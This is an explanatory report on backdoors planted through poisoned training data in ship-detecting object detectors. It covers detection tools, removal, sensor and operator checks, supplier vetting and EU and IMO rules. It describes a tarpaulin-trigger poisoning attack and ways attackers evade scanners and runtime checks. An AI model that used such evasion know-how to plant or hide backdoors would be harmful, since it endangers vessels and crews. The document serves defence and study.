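A large enough patch can fool almost any model, so the evidence for a backdoor is a patch much smaller than the one needed to fool a clean model. Since the company does not know the attacker's aim, it has to repeat the search for every combination of a true class and a wrong answer. With twelve classes of vessel, and "background" as an additional wrong answer for attacks that make a vessel vanish, that makes 144 searches.

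Candidate boxes make each search for a trigger harder. SSD, a common detector, produces 8,732 of them for one image and discards nearly all, leaving about eight on average in COCO photographs. Many candidates surround the same object. One backdoored detector that Shen and colleagues examined had 84 candidates around an object, and the real trigger affected only ten of them, about 12%. A search that tries to change all 84 at once is therefore guided mostly by boxes that the trigger does not affect.

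In a vanishing attack, most candidate boxes around an object (85% in one example) are already classified as background. The average loss can therefore be low before the search has found a working pattern. Shen and colleagues show a search whose loss had fallen below 0.1 even though its pattern had not made any object vanish.

When the program Django searches a detector for a backdoor, it gives more weight to boxes that overlap the object well and whose predicted class is close to changing. Once a box's class has changed, its weight drops and the search moves on to others. In tests on 168 detectors, Django improved on six earlier methods by up to 0.38 in AUROC, calculated over detectors instead of images. The tests covered only patch triggers.

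Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2024) reduced the number of possibilities further in *ODSCAN*. They observed that a trigger seldom has a consistent effect on distant objects, so their program checks only boxes near the chosen object. It treats an attack that shifts a box to one side as two ordinary misclassifications, because the detector has in effect classified the original box as background and a neighbouring background box as the object. Before the main search, the program picks out the most likely pairs of classes using small differences in behaviour that poisoning leaves behind.

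ODSCAN took about seven minutes per model. It needs the detector's weights and usually about 20 clean images per class, which the ship company has. It averaged 94% accuracy on 594 detectors, about half of them backdoored, compared with 61% for methods adapted from image classifiers.

If that accuracy applied equally to clean and backdoored detectors, and one delivery in 100 were poisoned, a detector that failed the scan would have about a one in seven chance of having a backdoor. That would justify searching the training data, but not accusing the supplier. A detector that passed would have less than a one in 1,000 chance of having a backdoor, provided the attacker had used a trigger of the kind the scan looks for.

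Cheng and colleagues point out that attackers can train a model to respond only to the exact trigger, so that an approximate reconstruction has no effect. Their attacker controls training. A data supplier could partly achieve this by adding images of boats with plain orange tarpaulins, correctly boxed. These would narrow the trigger, which also makes it harder to reconstruct.

### What the TrojAI programme found

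Both programs took part in a competition run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA as part of TrojAI, the programme whose final report Reese and colleagues wrote. TrojAI began work in 2020 and added removing backdoors to its goals in 2022. It focused on finished models because many organisations get models from others and never see the training data. It did not cover finding poisoned images in a dataset.

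Two of the competition's rounds involved object detectors. In the later one, the teams received 185 detectors to practise on, 89 of which had backdoors. ODSCAN scored an AUROC of 0.926, and the next best reconstruction method scored 0.763. Weight analysis, which looks for odd statistics in a model's weights, scored at most 0.694.

Weight analysis did better in the earlier round, where ODSCAN came second with 0.951. Cheng and colleagues think that round suited weight analysis because all the detectors came from two designs and one dataset. To use weight analysis, the ship company would need many clean and backdoored detectors like its own for comparison. Reconstruction needs only the company's detector and some clean images, but takes more computing.

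Reese and colleagues call reconstruction "arguably the most successful approach" in the competition, especially as the models grew larger. They also found that methods developed for one kind of AI often fail on another. ODSCAN's results on photographs from the competition are therefore only a rough guide to how it would perform on ships, where many objects are tiny.

Reconstruction can also reveal natural Trojans, which nobody planted. The company should fix those too, since an attacker could exploit them just as well.

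### Removing a backdoor

According to Reese and colleagues, removing a backdoor completely without harming normal performance is an unsolved problem. Attempts in the programme reduced the threat, but nobody could be sure that a repaired model was clean.

The simplest way to try to remove a backdoor is to fine-tune the model on clean images. *BadDet+* tested this on traffic-sign detectors with 50 or 100 clean images, repeating each test ten times with different images. In most cases, vanishing attacks still succeeded more than 40% of the time, both after ordinary fine-tuning and after a variant that looks for weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly. The attacker in those tests controlled training and poisoned half the images, so the attacks were stronger than a data supplier could manage. But a class-changing backdoor planted through data alone also survived in most tests, often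 better than the stronger attack did.

Another method, pruning, deletes the parts of a network that stay inactive on clean images. It relies on a pattern Gu and colleagues observed in their poisoned sign detector, where some neurons were active only when the trigger was in view. If the backdoor uses neurons that the detector also needs to recognise boats, pruning either leaves the backdoor in place or damages the detector. *BadDet+* did not test pruning, because the existing methods are built for image classifiers and adapting them to detectors takes considerable work.

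Høyheim and colleagues removed a backdoor more precisely by tracing which connections a network used with and without the trigger, then cutting those specific to the trigger. The network still worked normally afterwards, but it had only about 10,500 weights, compared with some 44 million in a Faster R-CNN. Its inputs were 121 measurements of network traffic, and the trigger always appeared in the same ones. A trigger such as a tarpaulin can appear anywhere in a photograph, so it has no fixed set of inputs to disconnect. The method also needs data that contains the trigger.

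*Towards Robust Object Detection* (2024) describes a method for finding and removing backdoors in multi-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN. According to *BadDet+*, it is the only removal method designed specifically for detectors, and it does not work on other detector designs.

Unlike the buyer of a finished model, the ship company still has the training images, so it can change the data and retrain. If reconstruction produces a chequered orange pattern, the company can search all 100,000 images for something similar, draw the missing boxes and train a new detector from scratch. If it cannot identify the trigger, it can train again without the supplier's images, which would remove anything the supplier could have planted but also mean losing the data it bought.

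### Checking frames at sea

A program on the ship can also check each frame for signs of a trigger. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* presents TRACE, which alters a frame in several ways, runs the detector on every version, and compares the results. TRACE does not need the training data or the detector's weights.

TRACE uses two kinds of alteration. To detect invented objects, it faintly blends other backgrounds into the frame. A detector's confidence in a real object depends partly on the surroundings, so it tends to vary with the background. If the supposed object is a trigger, the confidence hardly changes, because the detector has learned to respond to the pattern wherever it appears.

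Measuring a box's confidence does not work for a boat that has vanished, since there is no box to measure. TRACE therefore also adds small pictures of other objects. Detections of these objects stay fairly consistent in clean frames but vary more in frames with a trigger, probably because a trigger that suppresses one boat also suppresses nearby candidate boxes. For example, the detector might miss an added object near the tarpaulin but detect the same object elsewhere.

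TRACE scored about 30% higher in AUROC than earlier methods in tests with seven attacks. Stop signs caused false alarms because detectors recognise their uniform shape and colour whatever the background. TRACE compares such objects with reference pictures and ignores close matches. At sea, buoys and lifebuoys would probably need the same treatment. An attacker might then choose a trigger that resembles one of the reference pictures.

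The attacker could also make the backdoor depend on the background, for example by leaving out boxes only when the tarpaulin appears against a quay. The backdoor's effect would then change with the scene, as ordinary detections do. The paper claims that TRACE resists attackers who know how it works, but *BadDet+*, the later benchmark, did not test that claim.

Running TRACE on every frame would take a lot of computing. With the 50 backgrounds used in one of the paper's illustrations, a single camera recording 25 frames per second would require 1,250 detector runs a second. A ship could instead check one frame every second or two, which is frequent enough for a vessel that takes minutes to approach.

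The company must also decide how the ship should respond to an alarm. If the ship stops at every suspicious frame, anyone who can set off the alarm can stop the ship. Slowing down and calling the operator would be safer than ignoring the alarm and less disruptive than stopping.

### Radar, thermal cameras and ship-position broadcasts

Another sensor can find the boat even if the camera software misses it every time. The argument for this defence is based mainly on how the sensors work.

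Suppose, with invented figures, that the camera software normally misses a small boat 5% of the time and the radar misses it 20% of the time. If the misses are independent and the ship reacts when either sensor detects the boat, the ship misses it 1% of the time. If a trigger raises the camera's miss rate to 98%, the ship's miss rate rises to almost 20%. The ship is then about as safe as it would be with radar alone, so the company should judge whether the radar is safe enough on its own.

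The rule for combining sensors matters as much as the sensors. Waves produce false radar echoes, so a developer may want the camera to confirm an echo before the ship reacts. But then a backdoor in the camera software is enough to make the ship ignore the boat, even if the radar detects it. A safer rule would let the camera add obstacles but never cancel a steady radar echo on its own.

A radar that reports echoes by fixed rules does not depend on the supplier's images. That independence is lost if a single neural network takes in both the image and the echo and is trained on the supplier's annotations. Each time the supplier omits the box around a boat with a tarpaulin, the network is trained to treat that combination of image and echo as something other than a boat. It may then learn to disregard the echo whenever a tarpaulin is in view.

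Thermal cameras record heat instead of visible light, so the tarpaulin's orange squares may not show up. But the sheet can appear as a patch warmer or cooler than the deck. If the same supplier provides pairs of colour and thermal images and uses one set of boxes for both, the missing boxes affect both detectors. The thermal detector is a better check if its training images and annotations come from someone else. Fog and heavy rain can still impair both cameras at once.

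AIS position broadcasts do not depend on images either, but they rely on the other vessel to report its position accurately. They would help if someone hung a tarpaulin on a ferry with an honest crew, because the ferry would still broadcast its position. But a hostile crew can switch the transmitter off or send false data.

An attacker can also choose conditions that make several checks fail together, such as by using a small wooden boat that sends no AIS signal on a day with enough waves to confuse the radar. Failure rates measured separately in ordinary conditions would then understate the risk. The company should test the whole system with small, poorly reflecting boats in rough water, and switch the camera detector off for part of the test to see what the other sensors catch on their own.

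### Human operators

A person can still see a boat that a chequered tarpaulin hides from the detector, so an attentive operator is a strong check on this attack, but only if he is looking at the water. If the software alerts him only when the detector marks something, he gets no alert for a boat it misses. If he watches the detector's output on a screen, its boxes and class names can also mislead him.

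Companies can make operators less dependent on the detector. At regular intervals, they could show the camera picture alone and ask the operator to mark vessels before the detector's boxes appear. They could also occasionally remove a box from a recorded scene, leaving the live display unchanged, and measure how often the operator notices. These checks don't help an uncrewed boat that has lost its link to shore, but the boat could slow down enough to stop within the distance its radar reliably covers.

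## How can a buyer tell a trustworthy supplier from an impostor?

Besides inspecting the images and testing the detector, the ship company can investigate the seller of the images, preferably before paying. A delivery can end up poisoned in four ways, and a check that works for one may be useless for another.

An impostor may use a real vendor's name or invent a company. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes a case of the first kind in software. In late 2022, a malicious package appeared on a public index under the name "torchtriton", which belonged to a genuine component of the machine-learning library PyTorch. The standard installation tool gave that index priority, so it installed the malicious package, which then collected users' files.

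A hacked supplier is honest, but an intruder has changed the images or bounding boxes on its computers. A dishonest supplier poisons its own data. An honest supplier can also pass on sabotage by a dishonest subcontractor, such as an annotation firm that left out the boxes around boats with tarpaulins.

### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file's contents. Changing one pixel of an image gives a completely different string, and with a modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If the supplier publishes a hash for each image and for the annotation file, the company can recompute the hashes when the files arrive and find any file that has changed. The list of hashes should reach the company by a separate route, because someone who replaces the images in transit could also replace a list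 sent with them.

A digital signature also identifies the sender. The supplier keeps a secret number, the private key, and publishes a matching public key. The supplier's software combines the private key with the hash of the delivery to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits both the key and the data. A certificate authority, an organisation that checks identities, vouches that the public key belongs to the named company.

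A valid signature proves that somebody with the private key signed exactly this data and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the data was intact before it was signed. If the supplier deletes the bounding boxes around 100 boats and then signs the dataset, the company's signature check will still succeed. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance issued with agencies from seven other countries, warns that hashes and signatures verify data only against its source and do not cover changes made before publication.

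A signature check exposes an impostor using a real vendor's name, as long as the buyer got the vendor's public key from a reliable source. An impostor who registers his own company passes, because the key is his. If a real supplier is hacked, the check detects files altered after signing, but not files altered before signing or signed by the intruder with a stolen private key.

### The guidance of May 2025

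In May 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI, and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint advice that relies heavily on these tools. The advice is voluntary, and CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) only encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review it.

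NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) recommends that dataset compilers attach a hash to all raw data. It also recommends that the original version be signed and that anyone who later changes the data sign the change. When they publish the dataset, compilers should certify, as best they can, that it contains no malicious or inaccurate material.

Buyers should check a dataset as far as possible before taking it in, and sign the version they accept. They should keep it in a signed database that stores each lasting change as a new entry, so that nobody can alter the data unnoticed. Before each training run, they should verify the database's certificate and, if that fails, abort the run and look for changes. The agencies also want buyers to "strongly consider" requiring the supplier to formally certify that its systems contain no known compromised data.

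The word "known" limits that certificate to what the supplier is aware of. A supplier that has been hacked, or deceived by its annotation firm, can sign it in good faith, and a dishonest one will sign it anyway. The database is a good defence against tampering after delivery, such as the Plymouth team's USB program that altered stored training files. But it would also preserve the supplier's 100 poisoned images, because they were already poisoned on delivery.

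Signing each revision helps more with a dishonest subcontractor. If the annotation firm signs its bounding boxes, a company that later finds some missing knows whose work it was. Signing does not prevent the attack, but it would have helped the car-industry supplier whose team could not trace problems to particular versions of the annotations.

The guidance also recommends adding clean data so that it "outnumbers" the poisoned examples, if there are only a few of them. In the language-model tests by Souly and colleagues, however, extra clean text gave little protection. They did not test detectors, but the company should not count on its own 80,000 photographs to counteract the 100 poisoned ones among the 20,000 it bought.

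The later Australian guidance adds that buyers should identify subcontractors, put security requirements in contracts, and quarantine outside data on an isolated system until they have tested it. It also states that adversaries are already poisoning AI training data and that several organisations have been victims. It does not identify the organisations or the attacks, so it is hard to tell whether any involved a backdoor.

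### Why access control and encryption do not stop poisoning

Much ordinary data security consists of controlling who can read or change a file. In *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, a report for the Atlantic Council think tank, Sherman (2025) argues that these controls do not protect a developer from poisoned data.

Sherman gives an example he calls intentionally simplistic, in which an organisation scrapes training data from the web. Integrity checks during the download reveal only changes made after collection began, while encryption and access control make it harder to tamper with the stored copy. None of these measures protects against data that somebody poisoned before uploading it. The same reasoning applies to purchased data. Access control does not keep out a supplier who is allowed to write the files, and decrypting a poisoned image does not remove the poison.

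These measures still protect the supplier's and the buyer's computers from intruders. Sherman distinguishes suppliers who poison data on purpose from those whose poor security exposes their customers, and good access control directly addresses the second problem. For deliberate poisoning, he recommends filtering the data and running a set of checks he calls "Know Your Supplier".

### Signed capture records

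Signing can begin inside the camera. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft, publishes a specification for signed records called manifests. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), a manifest contains statements about who made a picture, how, where and when, and a hash ties the manifest to the picture. If someone makes a new picture from two older ones, its manifest can list both as "ingredients", and a buyer can trace the history through the older pictures' manifests.

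A supplier who pasted a tarpaulin into a signed photograph would break the original signature. He would then have to deliver the picture without a manifest or sign a new one that discloses or misrepresents the edit. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) mentions attackers who replace a manifest with one containing different statements. It also notes that a legitimate company can put a valid signature on a misleading statement.

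The record does not stop a supplier who hangs a real tarpaulin on a real boat as a backdoor trigger, because everything in it about the photograph is true. It also does not stop a dishonest annotator, because the bounding boxes are normally in a separate file.

Cameras can also be made to sign pictures they did not take. In September 2025 the photographer Adam Horshack got a Nikon Z6 III to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explains that he encoded the picture in Nikon's raw file format and exploited the camera's multiple-exposure mode. Nikon paused its authentication service and, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*, decided to revoke every certificate it had issued.

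Revoking the certificates did not fully solve the problem. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) tested the forged picture months after the revocation. One checking tool reported the signature as valid and another as invalid, and neither showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate. The specification makes checking for revocation optional.

Two of their other findings matter more to a buyer of ship images, who would want to know when and where each picture was taken. They replaced the trusted timestamp on a signed image, and the checking tools displayed the new date without a warning. They also changed the location in a photograph from a Google Pixel 10 Pro, which stores GPS data outside the part of the file that the signature covers. A checking tool certified under the C2PA's programme displayed the false position.

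Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that C2PA is promising but not ready for high-stakes uses such as legal evidence. One of them works at the NSA, which a year earlier had recommended content credentials, the kind of record C2PA defines. The two positions are compatible if a buyer treats the record as one piece of evidence among several.

A missing record is an even weaker clue. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the records are optional and that screenshots, re-encoding and most upload paths remove them. Compilers of ship datasets usually extract still frames from video and resize them, which would probably remove the records too unless their software signed each new file. Signatures can also stop working with age, and a vessel may use a detector for well over a year. An image from a pilot project run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the check in January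 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed.

### Datasheets and inventories

A buyer can also ask the supplier to describe the dataset in writing. *Datasheets for Datasets*, a well-known template from 2021, has 57 questions about why and how a dataset was made, what it contains and who maintains it. For the ship company, the useful answers would identify the cameras, the waters and the annotation firm, and give the rules for leaving objects unlabelled. With those rules, the company could have told whether a missing box in a merged dataset was allowed.

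A dishonest supplier can invent answers to all 57 questions in a datasheet, so a completed datasheet doesn't prove that the supplier is trustworthy. Specific answers are still useful because they give the buyer something to check. For example, a buyer might be able to disprove "the ferry pier at Split, 14 May 2023, 9:20", but "various cameras, 2019 to 2024" is too vague to test.

Machine-readable records make the same information easier to search. Croissant is a common format for describing datasets, and an AI bill of materials is an inventory of the models, datasets and licences in a product. If someone discovers a flaw in the Singapore Maritime Dataset, a company with complete inventories can quickly find every detector that used it, though the inventories would not reveal the flaw.

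These formats have spread quickly, but the records often lack provenance details. *CroissantMiner* (2026) reports that more than 700,000 datasets have Croissant records. Hosting platforms generate many of them automatically from the data files, so these records describe the data's structure but not who collected it or how. On Hugging Face, dataset owners fill in the responsible-AI sections of their dataset descriptions less than 2% of the time.

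*Croissant Baker* (2026) found a retrievable record for 426 of the 497 papers (86%) in the 2025 datasets track of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Of the 71 papers without one, 69 gave no public address for their data. The 86% figure therefore reflects where researchers host their datasets at least as much as how carefully they describe them.

The link from a finished model back to its training data is usually missing. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 1.92 million models on Hugging Face and found that 7.1% named their training datasets in the metadata. Of 3,338 datasets in its supply-chain sample, 35% had no README, the file that describes a dataset. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) generated inventories for models on the same site. All required fields were present, but many AI-specific fields were weak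 or empty.

All of these counts cover public repositories. No comparable survey covers commercial vendors of ship images, whose records may be better or worse. Tools that would show every change to a dataset since its creation are still "in development", according to the Australian guidance, updated in March 2026.

### Testing the supplier's story

The supplier writes his own datasheet and signs his own files, so the company learns more by comparing his account with evidence he does not control. Researchers have tried parts of the following checks for other purposes, but using them to expose a dishonest seller of ship images is still a proposal.

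#### Original files

A buyer could ask for the raw sensor files or original video behind some of the images. An impostor who copied pictures from the web will not have them. If the supplier pasted a tarpaulin into a harbour scene, it will be missing from the original. To fake the video, the supplier would have to make the tarpaulin move correctly with the boat from frame to frame.

The supplier can hash all his originals at delivery, and the company can then pick at random which ones he must hand over. The hashes prevent him from forging an original after learning which ones the company wants. If all 100 poisoned images contain pasted tarpaulins, a request for 500 originals has about a 92% chance of including at least one. The check fails if the supplier photographed a real tarpaulin instead of pasting one in. Horshack's trick also shows that a skilled forger can put an invented picture into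 a raw file.

#### Times, places and ship positions

If the supplier gives the time, place and viewing direction of each picture, the company can compare them with recorded AIS broadcasts. Suppose the camera points in direction $q$ and a ship lies in direction $r$. In an image $W$ pixels wide that covers an angle $F$, the ship should appear at about column

$$u=\frac{W}{2}\left(1+\frac{\tan(r-q)}{\tan(F/2)}\right)$$

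In an image 1,920 pixels wide that covers 60 degrees, a ship 10 degrees to the right of the centre should appear near column 1,253. If there is no ship there, the supplier may have given a false time or place. If there is a ship but no bounding box around it, the annotation may be wrong.

The match will never be exact. A ship crossing the view at 10 knots, 500 metres away, moves about 170 pixels in ten seconds, so the program has to estimate its position between AIS broadcasts. Other vessels may also hide it. The FVessel dataset already pairs video with AIS data, so the matching is feasible.

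An attacker can avoid the check by using small boats that do not broadcast AIS signals. An impostor with stolen photographs could also search old AIS records for a time and place that fit, although this gets harder with each identifiable ship in the picture. A signed capture record should make such lies harder, but only once attackers can no longer change its timestamp and GPS position.

#### Independent relabelling

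The company could have someone else redraw the boxes on a random sample of the delivered images, without seeing the supplier's boxes, and then use a program to list the differences. A sample of 2,000 images would include about ten of the 100 poisoned ones.

Suppose honest annotators overlook one boat in 50. If the sample contains ten different boats with chequered tarpaulins, the probability that all ten lack a box by accident is $0.02^{10}$, far below one in a trillion. This assumes that the mistakes are independent, which would be false if one annotator had misunderstood a rule. The company would know that the omissions were systematic and could ask the supplier to explain them.

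Relabelling is the best-tested of these checks. Kim and colleagues relabelled the Singapore dataset, and Iancu and colleagues relabelled the Turku images, but both teams did so for quality control and neither faced an attacker. Relabelling would also miss a clean-label attack.

#### A second supplier

For the classes that matter most, such as small fishing boats, the company could buy images from two suppliers with different owners and annotators. It could then train a detector on one supplier's images and run it on the other's to look for boats without bounding boxes.

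The Australian guidance similarly recommends training models on different datasets and comparing their outputs. But two ship detectors would agree on ordinary test images even if one had a backdoor. Comparing them on the suppliers' own images is more useful because the poisoned images contain the tarpaulin.

### Ownership checks and contracts

The checks Sherman calls "Know Your Supplier" are based on those used in banking and export control. The buyer finds out who owns a supplier, where it is registered, and whether a foreign government could influence it. The buyer should also vet the people the supplier hires, who might include freelance annotators with a history of illegal hacking. For a dataset on a university's website, Sherman would want to know whether the university made it or only hosts it, and whether outsiders can upload whatever they like.

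Banks and exporters have used such checks for years, but how well the checks expose data poisoners is unknown. They should work best against a hastily invented company. A state that wants to disable another country's ships can afford to run a firm with an office, real customers and several years of honest deliveries. Ownership checks also don't reveal whether an honest supplier has been hacked.

Contracts can give the buyer rights it would otherwise lack. Sherman suggests security requirements, independent audits and a statement of what the vendor does against poisoning. As a further proposal, the ship company could require the supplier to name every subcontractor, report break-ins, keep the original files for as long as the detector is in use, and let the company relabel a random sample before paying in full. An audit can find a shared password or an unlocked storage account, but it is unlikely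 to reveal that the owner himself deleted 100 boxes.

Liability clauses can deter a firm with money and a reputation to lose, but they do little to deter a foreign intelligence service or an impostor who can close his company the next day. The buyer would also have to prove after a collision that the images caused it. The supplier's signature on the original delivery would help, because the supplier could not easily deny having sent those exact files.

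The table rates each measure against the tarpaulin attack. The ratings are inferences from how the measures work, since nobody has tested them side by side.

| Measure | Impostor | Hacked supplier | Dishonest supplier | Dishonest subcontractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File hashes | Reveal swapped files if the hashes come from the real vendor | Reveal changes made after hashing | No help | No help |
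| Digital signature | Exposes a borrowed name but not an invented one | Reveals changes made after signing | Ties him to the files afterwards | Ties the firm to its work, if it signed |
| Access control and encryption | No help | Can keep the intruder out | No help | Little help, because the firm needs access |
| Signed capture record | May expose copied or edited pictures | May expose edited pictures | May expose edits but not staged scenes | May expose edits but not missing boxes |
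| Datasheet | Gives claims to check | No help | Gives claims to check | Names the firm, if complete |
| Machine-readable inventory | Little help | Shows which models to retrain | Shows which models to retrain | Shows which models to retrain |
| Ownership check | May expose an invented firm | No help | May expose a hostile owner | Works only if the buyer knows the firm |
| Original files | Expose pictures he did not take | Reveal edits if the originals are intact | Reveal edits, unless forged | Reveal edits if the supplier kept the originals |
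| Ship positions | Expose false times and places | Reveal missing boxes on ships with AIS | Reveal missing boxes on ships with AIS | Reveal missing boxes on ships with AIS |
| Independent relabelling | Finds false and missing boxes | Finds false and missing boxes | Finds false and missing boxes | Finds false and missing boxes |
| Second supplier | Helps if unconnected | Helps unless also hacked | Helps if unconnected | Helps if it uses other annotators |
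| Audit and liability clauses | Little help, because he can disappear | May expose weak security | May deter a firm with assets | Help if they cover subcontractors |

Relabelling works in all four columns because it can reveal missing boxes regardless of who removed them. A company that can afford only one serious check should probably choose relabelling, and add hashes and signatures because they cost almost nothing. If it fears an attacker skilled enough to poison images without false boxes, it should also add ownership checks and original files. The programme described by Reese and colleagues recommends rigorous data sourcing as one of several layers, because no single organisation can fully vet the outside data and models it uses.

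### Cost, confidentiality and small suppliers

Companies buy images partly to save money, and checking them uses up some of the saving. Smith and Ingram observe that most organisations rely on public or commercial datasets because collecting and labelling enough data is too hard and expensive. If redrawing the boxes takes five minutes per image, 2,000 images take about 167 hours, or a month's work for one person. That is a large expense for a small firm, but a tenth of the work of annotating the whole delivery. The new boxes would also reveal honest mistakes that reduce the detector's accuracy, so the company would benefit even without an attack.

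Suppliers have reasons to keep details secret. Competitors could use a list of subcontractors to decide whom to hire, and exact times and places could reveal a naval customer's patrol routes. Sherman concedes that much of the data supply chain is opaque, but says companies already use audits and continuous monitoring with software vendors that will not show their source code. An independent inspector could compare the original images with the delivered ones and report only the result. *Atlas* (2025) proposes signed records of each step in a dataset's processing, which let buyers check its history without direct access to the data. But a buyer who sees only the records still has to trust whoever made them.

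Strict requirements could also exclude small suppliers, such as a harbour photographer who has never heard of C2PA and cannot pay for an audit. The company would then lose some of the few available pictures of rare vessels. Large vendors are not necessarily safer, since they have more employees, more subcontractors and more customers worth attacking. The company could instead pay for the checks itself and base them on how it will use the images. It might do only a light check on a stranger's pictures of large container ships, which it can match with AIS, but relabel all the stranger's pictures of small wooden boats.

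The May 2025 guidance is stricter about web-crawled data, advising organisations that cannot carry out the necessary checks not to use it until some trust infrastructure exists. This would rule out much of the public data for ship detection, because most of the varied public datasets include images from the internet. A small developer that followed the advice would have to take more of its own pictures or sell a detector that recognises fewer kinds of boat, and the second option has its own safety risks.

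## What do laws and safety standards require of bought data?

No law requires the ship company to follow the May 2025 guidance. The European Union's AI Act has binding rules on the origin of training data and on data poisoning. But most of these rules do not apply directly to equipment for ships, cars, trains or aircraft, and they take effect for other products only in December 2027 or August 2028.

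The Act places its main duties on providers of "high-risk" AI systems. The provider is the company that sells the system under its own name. In the example, that is the ship company, not the image supplier. A provider outside the EU has the same duties if it sells there (text of the Act in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

### Data quality and data poisoning in the AI Act

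According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, providers must have suitable practices for managing their training, validation and test data, including its origin, collection, annotation and cleaning. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". It must also reflect the setting in which the system will operate, including its geography.

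Article 10 does not mention tampering, but a missing box around a boat is an error even if someone removed it deliberately. The supplier's 100 poisoned images would therefore count against the dataset's quality. It is unclear how much they would count, because "to the best extent possible" allows for ordinary mistakes, and some annotation companies aim for only 95% accuracy. The images in a clean-label attack might contain no errors of the kind Article 10 describes.

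The duty to reflect local conditions could make an attack easier, because it gives companies a reason to buy data. A company whose own photographs all come from the North Sea needs pictures of Asian harbours before it can sell its software there, and buying them is the quickest way to get them.

Article 15 covers data poisoning. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, technical solutions must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks on the training data. The same provision covers poisoned pretrained components, such as downloaded weights, which many developers start from.

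The duty seems more naturally read as covering a dishonest supplier, because the buyer never authorised sabotage and the sentence on poisoning does not limit who the attacker may be. A lawyer could still argue that a supplier with permission to deliver images is not an "unauthorised" third party. No court can have tested either reading, since the duty does not apply yet.

Article 15 also doesn't specify how much checking is enough. One company might relabel 2,000 bought images and another might only scan the files for malware, and both could call what they did a measure against poisoning. Technical standards should settle such questions, but they are late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives their delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

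The Omnibus also adds to the AI Act another way to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. A system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of products with digital parts, counts as meeting those requirements if its declaration of conformity covers them. It is not yet clear how closely assessors of general product security will examine training data.

### Contracts with suppliers

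Article 25 requires a written agreement between the provider and any third party that supplies an AI system, model, tools, services, components or processes for a high-risk system. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The Omnibus made breaches of this duty punishable by fines.

The list in Article 25 does not include datasets. An annotation firm arguably supplies a service, but a seller of finished images could claim to supply none of the listed things. The duty also does not apply to third parties who publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence, and this exemption may cover compilers of public ship datasets. A buyer who wants the original video or the names of subcontractors should require them in the contract rather than rely on Article 25.

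### Which products the rules reach, and when

Under Article 6(1) of the EU AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that is covered by certain EU product laws and needs an outside assessment before sale. Software that prevents collisions is clearly meant to count as a safety component. But the resulting duties depend on which section of Annex I lists the product law.

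Section A of the annex includes the law on medical devices, and the Act applies directly to high-risk systems in such products. Section B includes cars, railways and civil aviation. It also includes marine equipment and farm vehicles, according to the copy on the website of Dastra, a data-protection company. Under Article 2(2), the only parts of the Act that apply to Section B products are the classification rule, a provision on real-world testing, and some final articles, most of which amend other laws, so Articles 10, 15 and 25 do not apply to them directly.

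This exemption is older than the Omnibus. The earlier text of Article 2(2), which the Emerging Technology Observatory reproduces, already applied only a few articles to Section B products. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B.

| Product | How the Act's data rules reach it | From when |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices and others in Section A | Directly | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | The Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery law | By 2 August 2028 |
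| Marine equipment | The Commission must consider them when it sets technical specifications and testing standards | No date for the resulting rules |
| Cars, trains and aircraft | The Commission must consider them when it adopts certain rules under each sector's law | No date for the resulting rules |

(High-risk uses that the Act lists by purpose, such as remote biometric identification, have an earlier date, 2 December 2027.)

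A maker of camera-guided industrial machines can therefore expect requirements like those in Articles 10 and 15 by August 2028. The ship company has no such date. The article on marine equipment (European Commission, *Article 105*) requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account, but the Commission could adapt them considerably. The European Union expects sector laws to incorporate corresponding requirements "in due course".

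The ship company's software might not count as marine equipment. The Marine Equipment Directive covers equipment that needs a flag state's approval under international conventions, and a camera system sold as an extra aid to the crew may not need that approval. If it doesn't, the Act would probably not class the software as high-risk. The Act also exempts systems for exclusively military use, so it would not protect a navy that buys poisoned images.

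If a company sells the first unit of a high-risk system before the Act's rules take effect, it can keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. A detector that already has a backdoor could therefore stay on sale without anyone checking its training data under the Act.

### The code for autonomous ships

In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted the first international code for autonomous ships, the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2026), or MASS Code. The code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is voluntary. In its *MSC 111 summary report*, Lloyd's Register expects a mandatory version to enter into force on 1 January 2032.

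Marine Link's *IMO Adopts Global Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026) says the Code covers large cargo ships that trade internationally. It does not cover a small uncrewed boat like the one in the Plymouth trial. The Code is "goal-based", meaning it sets the result a ship must achieve and largely leaves the method to the designer. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) gives the overall goal as making autonomous ships as safe and secure as conventional ones.

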